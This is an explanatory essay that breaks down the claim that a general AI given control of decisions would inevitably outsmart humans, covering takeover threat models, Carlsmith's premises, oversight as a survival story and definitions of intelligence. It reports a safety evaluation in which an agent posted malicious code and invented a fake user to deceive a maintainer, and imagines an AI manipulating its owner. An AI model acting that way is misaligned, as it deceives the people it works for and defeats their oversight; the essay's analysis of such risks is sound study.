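# Would a General AI Given Control of Decisions Inevitably Outsmart Humans? How to Take the Question Apart and Judge It

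## What the claim says and where it comes from

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks, usually judged against the range humans can do. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, does one kind of task. Since the early days of electronic computers, mathematicians and philosophers have asked what would happen if a general AI came to think better than its makers. A common answer, also widespread outside universities, is that it would inevitably outsmart humans once they gave it control of decisions.

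The claim is that if people let a broadly capable AI make important decisions, it will sooner or later get its way against them, whatever precautions they take. Suppose the owner of a chain of hardware shops lets an AI set prices, choose whom to hire and invest the spare cash. The claim comes true if she and the AI disagree and the AI prevails by thinking better. For example, she may want to sell the investments, but the AI, which pursues a higher return, prepares forecasts that talk her out of it or has already hired managers who will side with its plan. The claim does not come true if the AI doubles profits as she wanted, or if it misprices the paint and she switches it off. For the outcome to be inevitable, the AI would have to prevail in every such firm, however careful the owner.

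An AI could also do great damage without outsmarting anyone. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (Scientific American, 2015), the neuroscientist Christof Koch gave the example of a narrow program told to maximise return on investment at all costs, which might set off a war and profit by hedging shares in the affected industries. A disaster in the hardware firm would therefore not settle whether the claim is right.

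### Turing, Good and Bostrom

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote that once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Muehlhauser (2012) lists these lines in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, as a statement that machine takeover might soon follow machine intelligence. Turing had been describing ways a computer might learn and improve. He presented the outcome as likely, and in these lines he predicted neither a date nor a catastrophe. He also wrote of machines taking control rather than being given it.

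I. J. Good, chief statistician in Turing's wartime codebreaking team, worked out how machines might get so far ahead. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) imagined a machine that could design a better machine. He expected an "explosion" to follow, after which people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and he thought it important "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

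Six years later, Good (1965) gave the fuller and much better known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

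Good applied the word "unquestionably" to the growth of machine intelligence, and only on the supposition that somebody had already built the first ultraintelligent machine. His claim about control was conditional. That machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations sometimes omit this condition. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), ends its quotation just before it, so readers cannot tell from the quotation that Good thought control possible.

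Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He put such a machine's value at a "megakeynes", a million times an economist's estimate of what John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, but added that he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative and that the human race might become redundant. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. He labelled this an opinion, and it turned out to be wrong.

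Computer scientists of the period disagreed about the danger. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe a poll of sixty-seven British and American researchers that Donald Michie published in 1973. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

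The present vocabulary comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* tentatively defines a superintelligence as any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. Someone can accept this definition and still doubt that a superintelligence will ever exist, that it would want anything its makers do not want, or that anyone would put it in charge.

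Bostrom makes a separate argument, which he illustrates with gorillas. Their fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves, and if machine brains surpass human brains in general intelligence, our fate would similarly depend on the machines. The publisher of the 2016 paperback of his *Superintelligence* describes the step from intelligence to power cautiously, writing that such a machine "could become very powerful". Gorillas depend both on people who hunt them and on people who guard them, so the comparison supports the claim that machines would decide our fate, but not any claim about what they would decide.

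Bostrom (2014) goes further than this in *Superintelligence*. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reads him as holding that catastrophe is the likely default unless people take great care over the design and governance of such a system, and that a single AI project might get far enough ahead of the others to achieve its goals across the globe. Bostrom also spends much of the book on methods of control, which suggests that he does not think the outcome is fixed. In the opening chapter, he writes that he considers a very good or very bad outcome somewhat more likely than a more balanced one.

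Brundage also reports two objections that apply to Good's intelligence explosion as much as to Bostrom's. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks through many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that machines might reach a limit because the difficulty of problems grows exponentially. Both objections concern a step that Good took very quickly. A machine that designs better than any person can improve on its own design, but his definition does not establish how large the improvement is or whether the next one is harder to find.

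In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked AI researchers and philosophers about the long-run effect of a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. About a third of those invited replied, 170 people in all, and their answers varied widely. On average, they gave an 18 per cent chance to an existential catastrophe and a 24 per cent chance to an extremely good outcome.

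### Who holds a version of it now

In November 2026, two prominent researchers described versions of this worry at the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto. The host, Geoffrey Hinton, won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, the technology behind current AI. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he said that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to make sure it stays under control. He compared human supervision of such a system to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult, and said that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling more intelligent ones. That remark allows for exceptions, and his main point was that nobody knows a method of control. He did not offer a proof that none exists.

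The lecturer, Paul Christiano, helped to develop the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports his opening statement that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover, Christiano meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge on Earth, as humans are today, and that a person would be as helpless to stop them as to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development goes on as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that his estimate for the next year alone was about 10 per cent.

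These probabilities are very high for such an event, but still far from "inevitably". Christiano tied the coin flip to the speed of development and hoped that governments would slow it, though he thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even then. He also distinguished takeover from death. He considered it reasonably likely that many people would die, and said a takeover would end human self-determination even if they did not. Retellings easily blur such distinctions. Wells ran his article under the line that AI "will probably kill most of us", but in the remarks he quotes, Christiano said that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, which could be true even if the chance of dying that way were well below one half.

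Other researchers reject how the claim is framed. Yann LeCun, also a pioneer of neural networks, argues that a superintelligent machine would have no built-in drive to preserve itself. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we should compare humans and AI by their power over the world, which talk of intelligence obscures.

AI has changed a great deal since these arguments began. In December 2026 the strongest models work as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use AI. The same models still fail at some things that almost anyone can do, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel coined the term "strange intelligence" for this mixture of abilities.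 Methods for making the models pursue the goals their developers intend remain imperfect. Whether the models count as general AI depends on the definition. No public model greatly exceeds people in virtually all mental tasks, so none is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

### The words in the claim

Definitions of general AI differ even when they sound alike. Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, describes it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" (quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel). Bostrom's definition requires common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across many domains. Critics doubt that "general intelligence" refers to any single measurable thing.

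Each definition also needs a comparison group of humans. Good chose the cleverest individual. Müller and Bostrom chose "a typical human", and one expert replied that they could not say what that was. An earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), uses "the best human brains". It excludes companies and the scientific community as superintelligences, on the grounds that they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does, such as hold a real-time conversation. An AI could therefore surpass every individual and still face a group as its opponent, such as a tax authority, a rival firm or a team of experts with AI of their own. The owner of the hardware shops, for instance, has the help of accountants, a bank and a lawyer.

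Outsmarting someone means getting one's way against them by thinking better, so it requires a conflict, which scoring well on a test does not. In Toronto, Christiano gave an example from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. As Field tells it, an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude had posted malicious code to a public software site, but the person who maintained the project was an obstacle. The agent then tried to outsmart the maintainer by inventing a second user to vouch for the code.

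Control of decisions is the power to settle what is done in some area. It varies in scope, in how easily people can take it back and in how visible its use is, and none of these has to increase with intelligence. Bostrom describes an example from 6 May 2010, when a mutual fund company started a program to sell a large number of futures contracts on the US stock market, at a speed tied to trading volume. Other trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. The selling program treated the extra volume as a sign of a healthy market and sold even faster. A trillion dollars in share value briefly disappeared. An automatic circuit breaker then halted trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and soon recovered most of the loss. The exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades. The programs were not especially intelligent. They had control because people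 had given it to them, until the circuit breaker that people had installed in advance stopped them.

Giving an AI control is different from an AI taking it, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. When a firm's owner lets an AI set her prices, she makes a decision that she can limit, watch and reverse, and anyone can check the AI's permissions to see how much she has handed over. If the AI gets into the firm's bank account without her permission, she has made no such decision, and the questions are whether it would try and whether it could. The first case can become the second if she asks for control of prices back and the AI doesn't return it. Turing wrote of machines taking control, and Good wrote in 1959 of people handing problems over. The popular claim begins with people giving an AI control and ends with the AI defeating them, so its parts need to be judged in turn: what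 the AI can do, what people have let it control, what it would do with that control, who would be harmed, and whether any of this has to happen.

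## Splitting the question into claims that can be judged separately

The popular claim, put as a question, is whether a general AI given control of decisions would inevitably outsmart us. People can answer no because they think nobody will build such an AI or put it in charge, because they think it would have no reason to oppose anyone, or because they think it would oppose people and lose. These reasons are so different that a "no" alone tells us very little about what someone believes. Yann LeCun, who rejects the idea of a built-in drive to self-preservation, would presumably say no. Strictly speaking, so would Paul Christiano, because he gives even odds, which is less than "inevitably".

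Answering with a plain yes or no also means accepting claims that nobody has argued for. These are the question's presuppositions, the claims that both answers take for granted. If a customer asks the owner of the hardware shops whether she has stopped overcharging for paint, either answer would be an admission that she used to, so she can deny it only by rejecting the question.

One way to find a question's presuppositions is to write out both answers and look for what they share. "A general AI, once given control, would inevitably outsmart us" and "A general AI, once given control, would not inevitably outsmart us" both presuppose that general AI is a definite kind of thing, that people hand over control at some moment, and that humans are a single group on the opposite side from the AI. Some of these assumptions may be true, but anyone who answers yes or no accepts them without examining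 them.

### Underlining the loaded words

The way to split the question is to underline each word that contains an assumption, write out the assumption, and turn it into a separate question. Here the words are *general*, *given*, *control*, *outsmart* and *inevitably*.

Calling an AI "general" assumes that its abilities add up to one quantity, on which it ranks above or below a person. It can also assume part of the conclusion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes general AI as performing most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Someone who accepts that definition and grants that the AI is general has nearly granted that it could win an argument with the shop owner. They grant much less if "general" means only that the AI matches a typical human.

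"Given" implies that people hand over control knowingly, and "once" suggests that they do it all at one time. But the owner might let the AI set prices in March, approve refunds in June and choose suppliers by autumn, without ever deciding to put it in charge. "Control" also groups together decisions that are not equally easy to reverse. The owner could take back control of paint prices in an afternoon, but she might need a year to replace the suppliers.

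"Outsmart" implies that the AI is pursuing something its owner does not want, and that better thinking decides the conflict. A contract, a bank's refusal or an off switch might decide it instead. "Inevitably" rules out exceptions and sets no deadline for the claim to come true.

These assumptions need different kinds of evidence, so it helps to sort them into three groups. Some are claims about what AI can do and what it would try to do. Tests, contests and experiments provide evidence about these. Others are claims about risk: how much control people have handed over, what harm would follow and how likely it is. The rest are claims about the question itself, such as whether "general intelligence" refers to anything measurable and whether different wording would get different answers. Confusing the groups leads to bad arguments. For example, a record score on a mathematics test is evidence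 of an AI's ability, but it doesn't show how many firms let an AI spend their money.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Researchers have already split some related claims in this way. One is the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) divided the argument for it into six premises. He set 2070 as the date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the premises came true.

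He gave each premise a conditional probability, which is the chance that it is true if the premises before it are true. For instance, he gave premise 3 a 40 per cent chance of being true if premises 1 and 2 are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all the premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Chance, if all earlier premises are true | Chance that all premises so far are true |
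|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would do for those plans | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
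| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith called his figures unstable and subjective. When he used low and high guesses for each premise, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his total had risen above 10 per cent, but he did not revise his figures for the individual premises.

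Events since 2021 bear most directly on the figure for premise 1. A reader who now treats that premise as certain and changes nothing else gets a total of about 8 per cent. But the other figures should probably change too. Carlsmith remarked under premise 3 that fifty years is a long time to learn how to build safer systems, and there will be less time if powerful AI arrives much sooner.

Carlsmith's argument requires less than the popular claim in some respects and more in others. The AI only has to excel at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, and does not have to be general. Nobody has to give it control either, since premises 4 and 5 concern power that it seeks in ways nobody intended. But premise 5 requires the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, which goes far beyond outsmarting the owner of some shops. Carlsmith thought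 that AI systems able to cause a trillion dollars of damage, which he put at roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would not necessarily go on to disempower humanity.

The argument can sensibly be split in other ways. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument with a different list of claims. It has a separate step for whether AI systems will know that they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use. It also separates having goals that conflict with human goals from seeking power to achieve them. That distinction is useful in the hardware firm example, where the AI might favour a higher return than the owner wants but do nothing to stop her from selling the investments.

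### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with a shorter argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. These three philosophers then ask how humanity might survive all the same. They describe four main "survival stories":

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
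- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

The paper raises a difficulty for each. Steady gains from more computing power count against a technical plateau. A plateau would also have to keep AI below human level, because millions of human-level AIs in charge of much of the economy and many weapons might be dangerous enough. A ban would need worldwide agreement, but every country and company would have a reason to keep developing AI. An AI's goals could conflict with ours because resources are scarce and people plan to control AI. Oversight would have to become more reliable as the systems became more powerful, and people can make it only so reliable.

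Cappelen and colleagues compare the four stories to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. Catastrophe gets through only if all four fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance of failing, it is about 66 per cent.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that optimists would need unreasonable confidence in their survival stories to rule out any significant risk. How much confidence they need depends on what counts as significant. About 70 per cent confidence in each story is enough to bring the chance of catastrophe below 1 per cent, but that confidence has to be conditional. For oversight, it means being 70 per cent sure that people could detect and disable AI systems that are already extremely powerful, that no ban has stopped, and whose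 own goals do not hold them back. This is much harder to believe than the claim that oversight generally works.

This 6 per cent can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5 per cent because they measure different things. The 6 per cent only illustrates what even odds would imply, and Cappelen and colleagues have in mind a period of a few thousand years. Replying to critics, they point out that even nation-states carry serious risks of causing a catastrophe on the scale of extinction over such a period. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failing to survive. But they count a world in which AI holds political control and leaves people largely free in their personal lives as survival, though other people would call it defeat. An AI that outsmarted every government and then ruled mildly would therefore fulfil the popular claim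 without causing the catastrophe that Cappelen and colleagues have in mind.

*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a published reply to Cappelen and colleagues, describes their approach as a reversal of the usual one. Most debates assume that humanity survives and ask how catastrophe might come about. In their approach, a decision-maker assumes destruction and asks what could prevent it. Cappelen and colleagues welcome the change because it obliges people who doubt the risk to explain how humanity will survive. Someone with consistent opinions would reach the same probability of catastrophe from either starting point. Carlsmith tried this on himself by rewriting his premises as reasons why things would turn out well. He made the figures agree, at about a 95 per cent chance of avoiding the catastrophe, but doubted that the exercise removed much bias,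 since he was so used to thinking in terms of his original six premises.

### Mistakes in multiplying, and how to avoid them

The easiest mistake is to multiply probabilities that are not conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose the shop owner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI would try to block the sale of her investments, and a 10 per cent chance that her managers would side with it against her. Multiplying these gives 1 per cent. But an AI that meant to block the sale might have hired managers who were likely to side with it. If that raises the chance that they would do so to 60 per cent, the chance of both is 6 per cent.

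Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, saw this as the main fault in what he named the "multiple-stage fallacy", which is dividing an event into stages until their combined probability looks small. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Six stages at even odds give a combined probability below 2 per cent, yet Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky suspected that when Silver judged the later stages, he still pictured Trump as he was at the start, rather than as a candidate who had already won everything up to March.

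To avoid this, a forecaster has to imagine that the earlier steps have happened before choosing each figure, and consider what everyone would have learned from them. Carlsmith did this when he raised his estimate for premise 4 because, if premises 2 and 3 were true, people would already be building dangerous systems that were tempting to deploy. Yudkowsky warned that even people who know this rule adjust their estimates too little when they only imagine the earlier steps happening, and Carlsmith accepted that some of this bias might remain in his figures.

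Reluctance to give high probabilities causes a different problem. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, uses the example of Trump in late March 2016, when prediction markets gave him a 75 per cent chance of the nomination. That implied about an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates and, if he did, a 90 per cent chance of getting through the convention. Either figure alone might have sounded overconfident. But a cautious forecaster who never goes above 70 per cent for any stage will give a two-stage event at most a 49 per cent chance, and a six-stage event less than 12 per cent, however likely it really is. The estimate from the survival stories can be distorted in the same way, since adding a fifth story with even odds of failing would halve the 6 per cent.

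Merging some of the steps is a useful check. Carlsmith reduced his six premises to three, with chances of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. If the total had jumped, he would have had reason to think the number of steps was distorting it. But in a short list, one broad premise can hide several conditions that all have to be true. Some events do depend on many conditions, and for those, multiplying the chances correctly gives a low probability.

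Multiplication also covers only the route whose steps are on the list. Somebody might build a power-seeking AI out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives of premise 2. Carlsmith therefore described his estimate as a lower bound, and thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. He deliberately left out catastrophes that do not centre on an AI seeking power, such as those in which the wrong people gain too much power through AI.

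The obvious reply is to add the missing routes without counting the same outcome twice, but *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that this can overcorrect. Ten independent routes with a modest-looking 5 per cent chance each give a 40 per cent chance that at least one happens. People can therefore push the total towards the answer they want by adding routes to raise it or steps to lower it.

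### Where people who disagree part ways

Carlsmith chose his steps by reasoning about the problem, as did Cappelen and colleagues. Another method is to study the arguments people have about AI and find where they start to disagree. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, did this with the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, many with prominent figures in AI. They released the study in December 2025 and later extended it to cover episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

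Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately turned each guest's remarks about AI into "reasoning chains", each a series of premises leading to a conclusion. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the results and produced a final version. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value judgement, and added premises the speaker had left unsaid. As a check, two doctoral students extracted chains by hand from thirty summaries. When they reviewed an improved version of the models' output, they found no invented material and one missing conclusion.

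The method yielded 1,943 conclusions about the risks of AI. For existential risk, the models paired optimistic chains with pessimistic ones from other speakers, making 9,182 pairs, and classified each pair by whether one person could hold both conclusions. They classified 7,526 pairs, about four in five, as incompatible. Because the pairs come from only about two hundred conclusions, Truong and colleagues based their margins of error on the conclusions rather than the pairs.

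The models then looked for the root of each disagreement, a clash that does not depend on an earlier one. Claims about causes accounted for 40.1 per cent of the roots and forecasts for 25.7 per cent, both well above what would be expected from the mix of premises in the chains. Current facts accounted for 19 per cent, about half the expected share. Value judgements accounted for 11 per cent and definitions for 4 per cent.

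One of the pairs is LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven disagreements between the two men, three of which were roots. The first is whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and the second is whether well-behaved AIs could contain rogue ones. The third is whether the long history of countermeasures against new technologies is any guide to a disaster that allows no second chance. The other four disagreements, including whether built-in rules could make an AI obey, depended on how gradual the improvement would be.

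The low figure for definitions suggests that analysing the popular claim word by word may not resolve much of the disagreement. Most of these speakers would still disagree about the danger even if they agreed on what "general" means. But guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of the public, and people who have never had to define general AI may disagree about the word more than they realise.

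Truong and colleagues also grouped the chains by causal story. One story, labeled "Intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable", is very close to the popular claim. In this story, AI quickly reaches and passes human intelligence. A vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones, so people cannot control it, negotiate with it or contest what it does. This imbalance exposes people to manipulation, abuse and catastrophe.

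Six chains from four speakers followed this pattern. A different pessimistic story was more common, appearing in fourteen chains from twelve speakers. In that story, a superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for people, which gives it a reason to act against them. The intelligence-gap story includes no such reason, so it supports the conclusion that people would be at the AI's mercy but doesn't show what the AI would do to them.

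The optimistic claim that most directly opposes it is "Control, not intelligence, determines AI existential risk", which has three chains from three speakers. They accept that an AI could be highly intelligent, but hold that people can still limit how independently it acts. They could therefore accept that the AI is general and still reject the claim because of what it assumes about control.

People sometimes adopt a whole group of opinions at once, and may never have examined some of them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) found that the opinions of 111 AI experts fell into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent.

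### The claims to test

Rewritten as statements that can be true or false independently, the question contains eight claims. They are easiest to test in this order:

1. General intelligence is one thing, and an AI can have more of it than a person. This is a claim about the question itself, because if it is false, the word "general" has to give way to a list of particular abilities.
2. The abilities of AI systems rise together, so that a system that excels at some mental tasks will excel at most others. This is a claim about AI.
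3. An AI with such abilities gets its way when it and people want different things, even if its opponents are a team or have AI of their own. This too is a claim about AI, and it is the core of "outsmart".
4. People have handed AI control of important decisions, or will do so, in a form that they cannot easily take back. This is a claim about risk, and it depends on what people do as much as on what AI can do.
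5. An AI with that control would use it against what people want. This is a claim about AI. Carlsmith's premises 3 and 4 cover much of it, and the alignment story denies its most extreme form.
6. Serious and lasting harm to people would follow. This is a claim about risk, corresponding roughly to Carlsmith's premises 5 and 6.
7. All of this has to happen, whatever precautions people take. This is also a claim about risk, and much stronger than anything in Carlsmith's argument, which assigns probabilities throughout.
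8. The answers people give depend on what they think about AI and its risks, and not on how somebody worded the question. This is a claim about the question itself, and it determines how much anyone can learn by asking it.

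## Deciding what general intelligence means and whether it can be ranked

The first of the eight claims is that general intelligence is a single quantity and that an AI can have more of it than a person. These two parts need separate treatment, because the owner of the hardware shops might conclude that general intelligence is not a single quantity and still find that an AI is better than she is at every task in her business.

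### Doing or learning, and which tasks

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun et al., 2026) sorts definitions of general AI by two choices. The first is whether an AI must already be able to do certain tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or the important things humans can do. Together these give eight possible meanings, and the popular claim that a general AI given control of decisions would inevitably outsmart humans means something different under each.

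The broadest definition in common use comes from the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), who wrote in *Universal Intelligence* that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They included every environment that a computer could simulate. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, counts only mental tasks that humans can do. OpenAI's charter limits the definition to paid work. The AI researcher François Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues reject all of these definitions and propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to exceed humans at anything important they do and to fill gaps in human abilities.

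| Definition | Do or learn | Which tasks | What it does to the popular claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Do, including what the agent learns on the way | Anything computable | Every agent has some degree of it, so the claim needs a threshold |
| Hassabis: "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" | Do | Human mental tasks | The AI can argue and bargain, but perhaps no better than people |
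| OpenAI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Do | Important human tasks | "Most" may leave out the skill that decides a conflict, and "highly autonomous" already grants the AI some control |
| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills | Learn | A stated range of tasks | The AI may lose its first conflicts and win later ones |
| Goldfeder and colleagues: able to learn to exceed humans | Learn | Anything important | If outsmarting people is important, the AI can learn it by definition |

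Whether general intelligence means doing tasks or learning them affects how much warning the owner would get. If a general AI is one that can already do the tasks, she can test its bargaining before she lets it run anything. If it is one that can learn them, a poor result today is weak evidence of how it will perform next month. LeCun favours the learning definition. In 2026, according to the news site The Decoder, he cited a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know", and suggested that current language models are not intelligent. Someone who judges systems by what they do can point to the open mathematical problems that AI has solved and conclude that the same models are intelligent.

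The list of tasks has also shrunk. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Robots kept struggling to handle objects, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the magazine that common definitions then lost their connection with the physical world. They narrowed to mental tasks, and later to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. That last definition still includes office politics, but an AI could meet it without being able to change a lock or carry a server out of the building, both of which the shop owner can do.

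Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of general intelligence to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They find the definitions based on human abilities inconsistent, because human abilities are not general. This is a fair objection to the word "general", but it does little to weaken the popular claim, which compares AI only with humans. Abilities that humans lack, such as echolocation, don't decide who controls a firm. To judge the claim, it is enough to list what people do when they plan, argue, bargain and check up on one another.

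In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AI levels from "No AI" to "Superhuman" and rated ChatGPT "Emerging". Scientific American points out that they did not specify which tasks to test or how many a system must master to count as general.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid such choices and give every possible agent, from a simple program to a person, a single number. In their set-up, each time an agent acts, its environment sends back an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

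An agent's intelligence is the total of its results in all environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
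- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.
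- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58.

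The measure gives a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, because Deep Blue can only play chess, a complex environment with a tiny weight. Legg and Hutter place it below a trivial program that only keeps a table of which actions have tended to bring rewards. That is reasonable for a measure of breadth, but Deep Blue would win every game of chess between them. So even if everyone accepted the scale, a higher score would not guarantee that an AI would prevail in a particular conflict.

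*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises a related objection. An agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, but almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits can store about a dozen letters of text. A dispute over the sale of a shop owner's investments, with managers, a bank and a lawyer, would surely take far more to describe, so skill at winning such a dispute would hardly affect the score.

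Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accepted this and hoped for tests that would approximate the score. They also admitted that a different reference machine could change how agents rank, though they expected the effect on highly intelligent machines to be minor if the reference machine was simple.

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be large enough to reverse the ranking. Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but K is in an exponent, so a change of 20 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a million. They started with AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They then described an environment that gives no further reward if the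 agent takes AIXI's first action, and full reward forever if it takes any other. On a second reference machine that puts nearly all the weight on this environment, the same agent scores close to zero. They used a similar method to prove that any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine.

Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". They deliberately picked reference machines that cause trouble for the measure, and they call those machines unnatural. With an ordinary reference machine, the measure would not rank doing nothing near the top. But nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. One attempt was to prefer machines that other machines can imitate with short programs, but the calculation had no solution. Another is to require a short translation to and from a standard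 machine, but somebody has to choose that standard. The most ambitious attempt at a neutral scale of intelligence therefore still depends on which reference machine its users choose.

### What "no free lunch" rules out

Some critics argue that general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They rely on the "no free lunch" theorems, under which all learning methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

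Suppose, for example, that the owner has recorded for a month whether she sold out of white paint each day, and wants to forecast the next three days. Each day she either sells out or doesn't, so there are eight possible outcomes. If all eight are equally likely whatever her records show, every forecast gets one and a half days right on average, so a forecast that follows the pattern in her records does no better than one that contradicts it.

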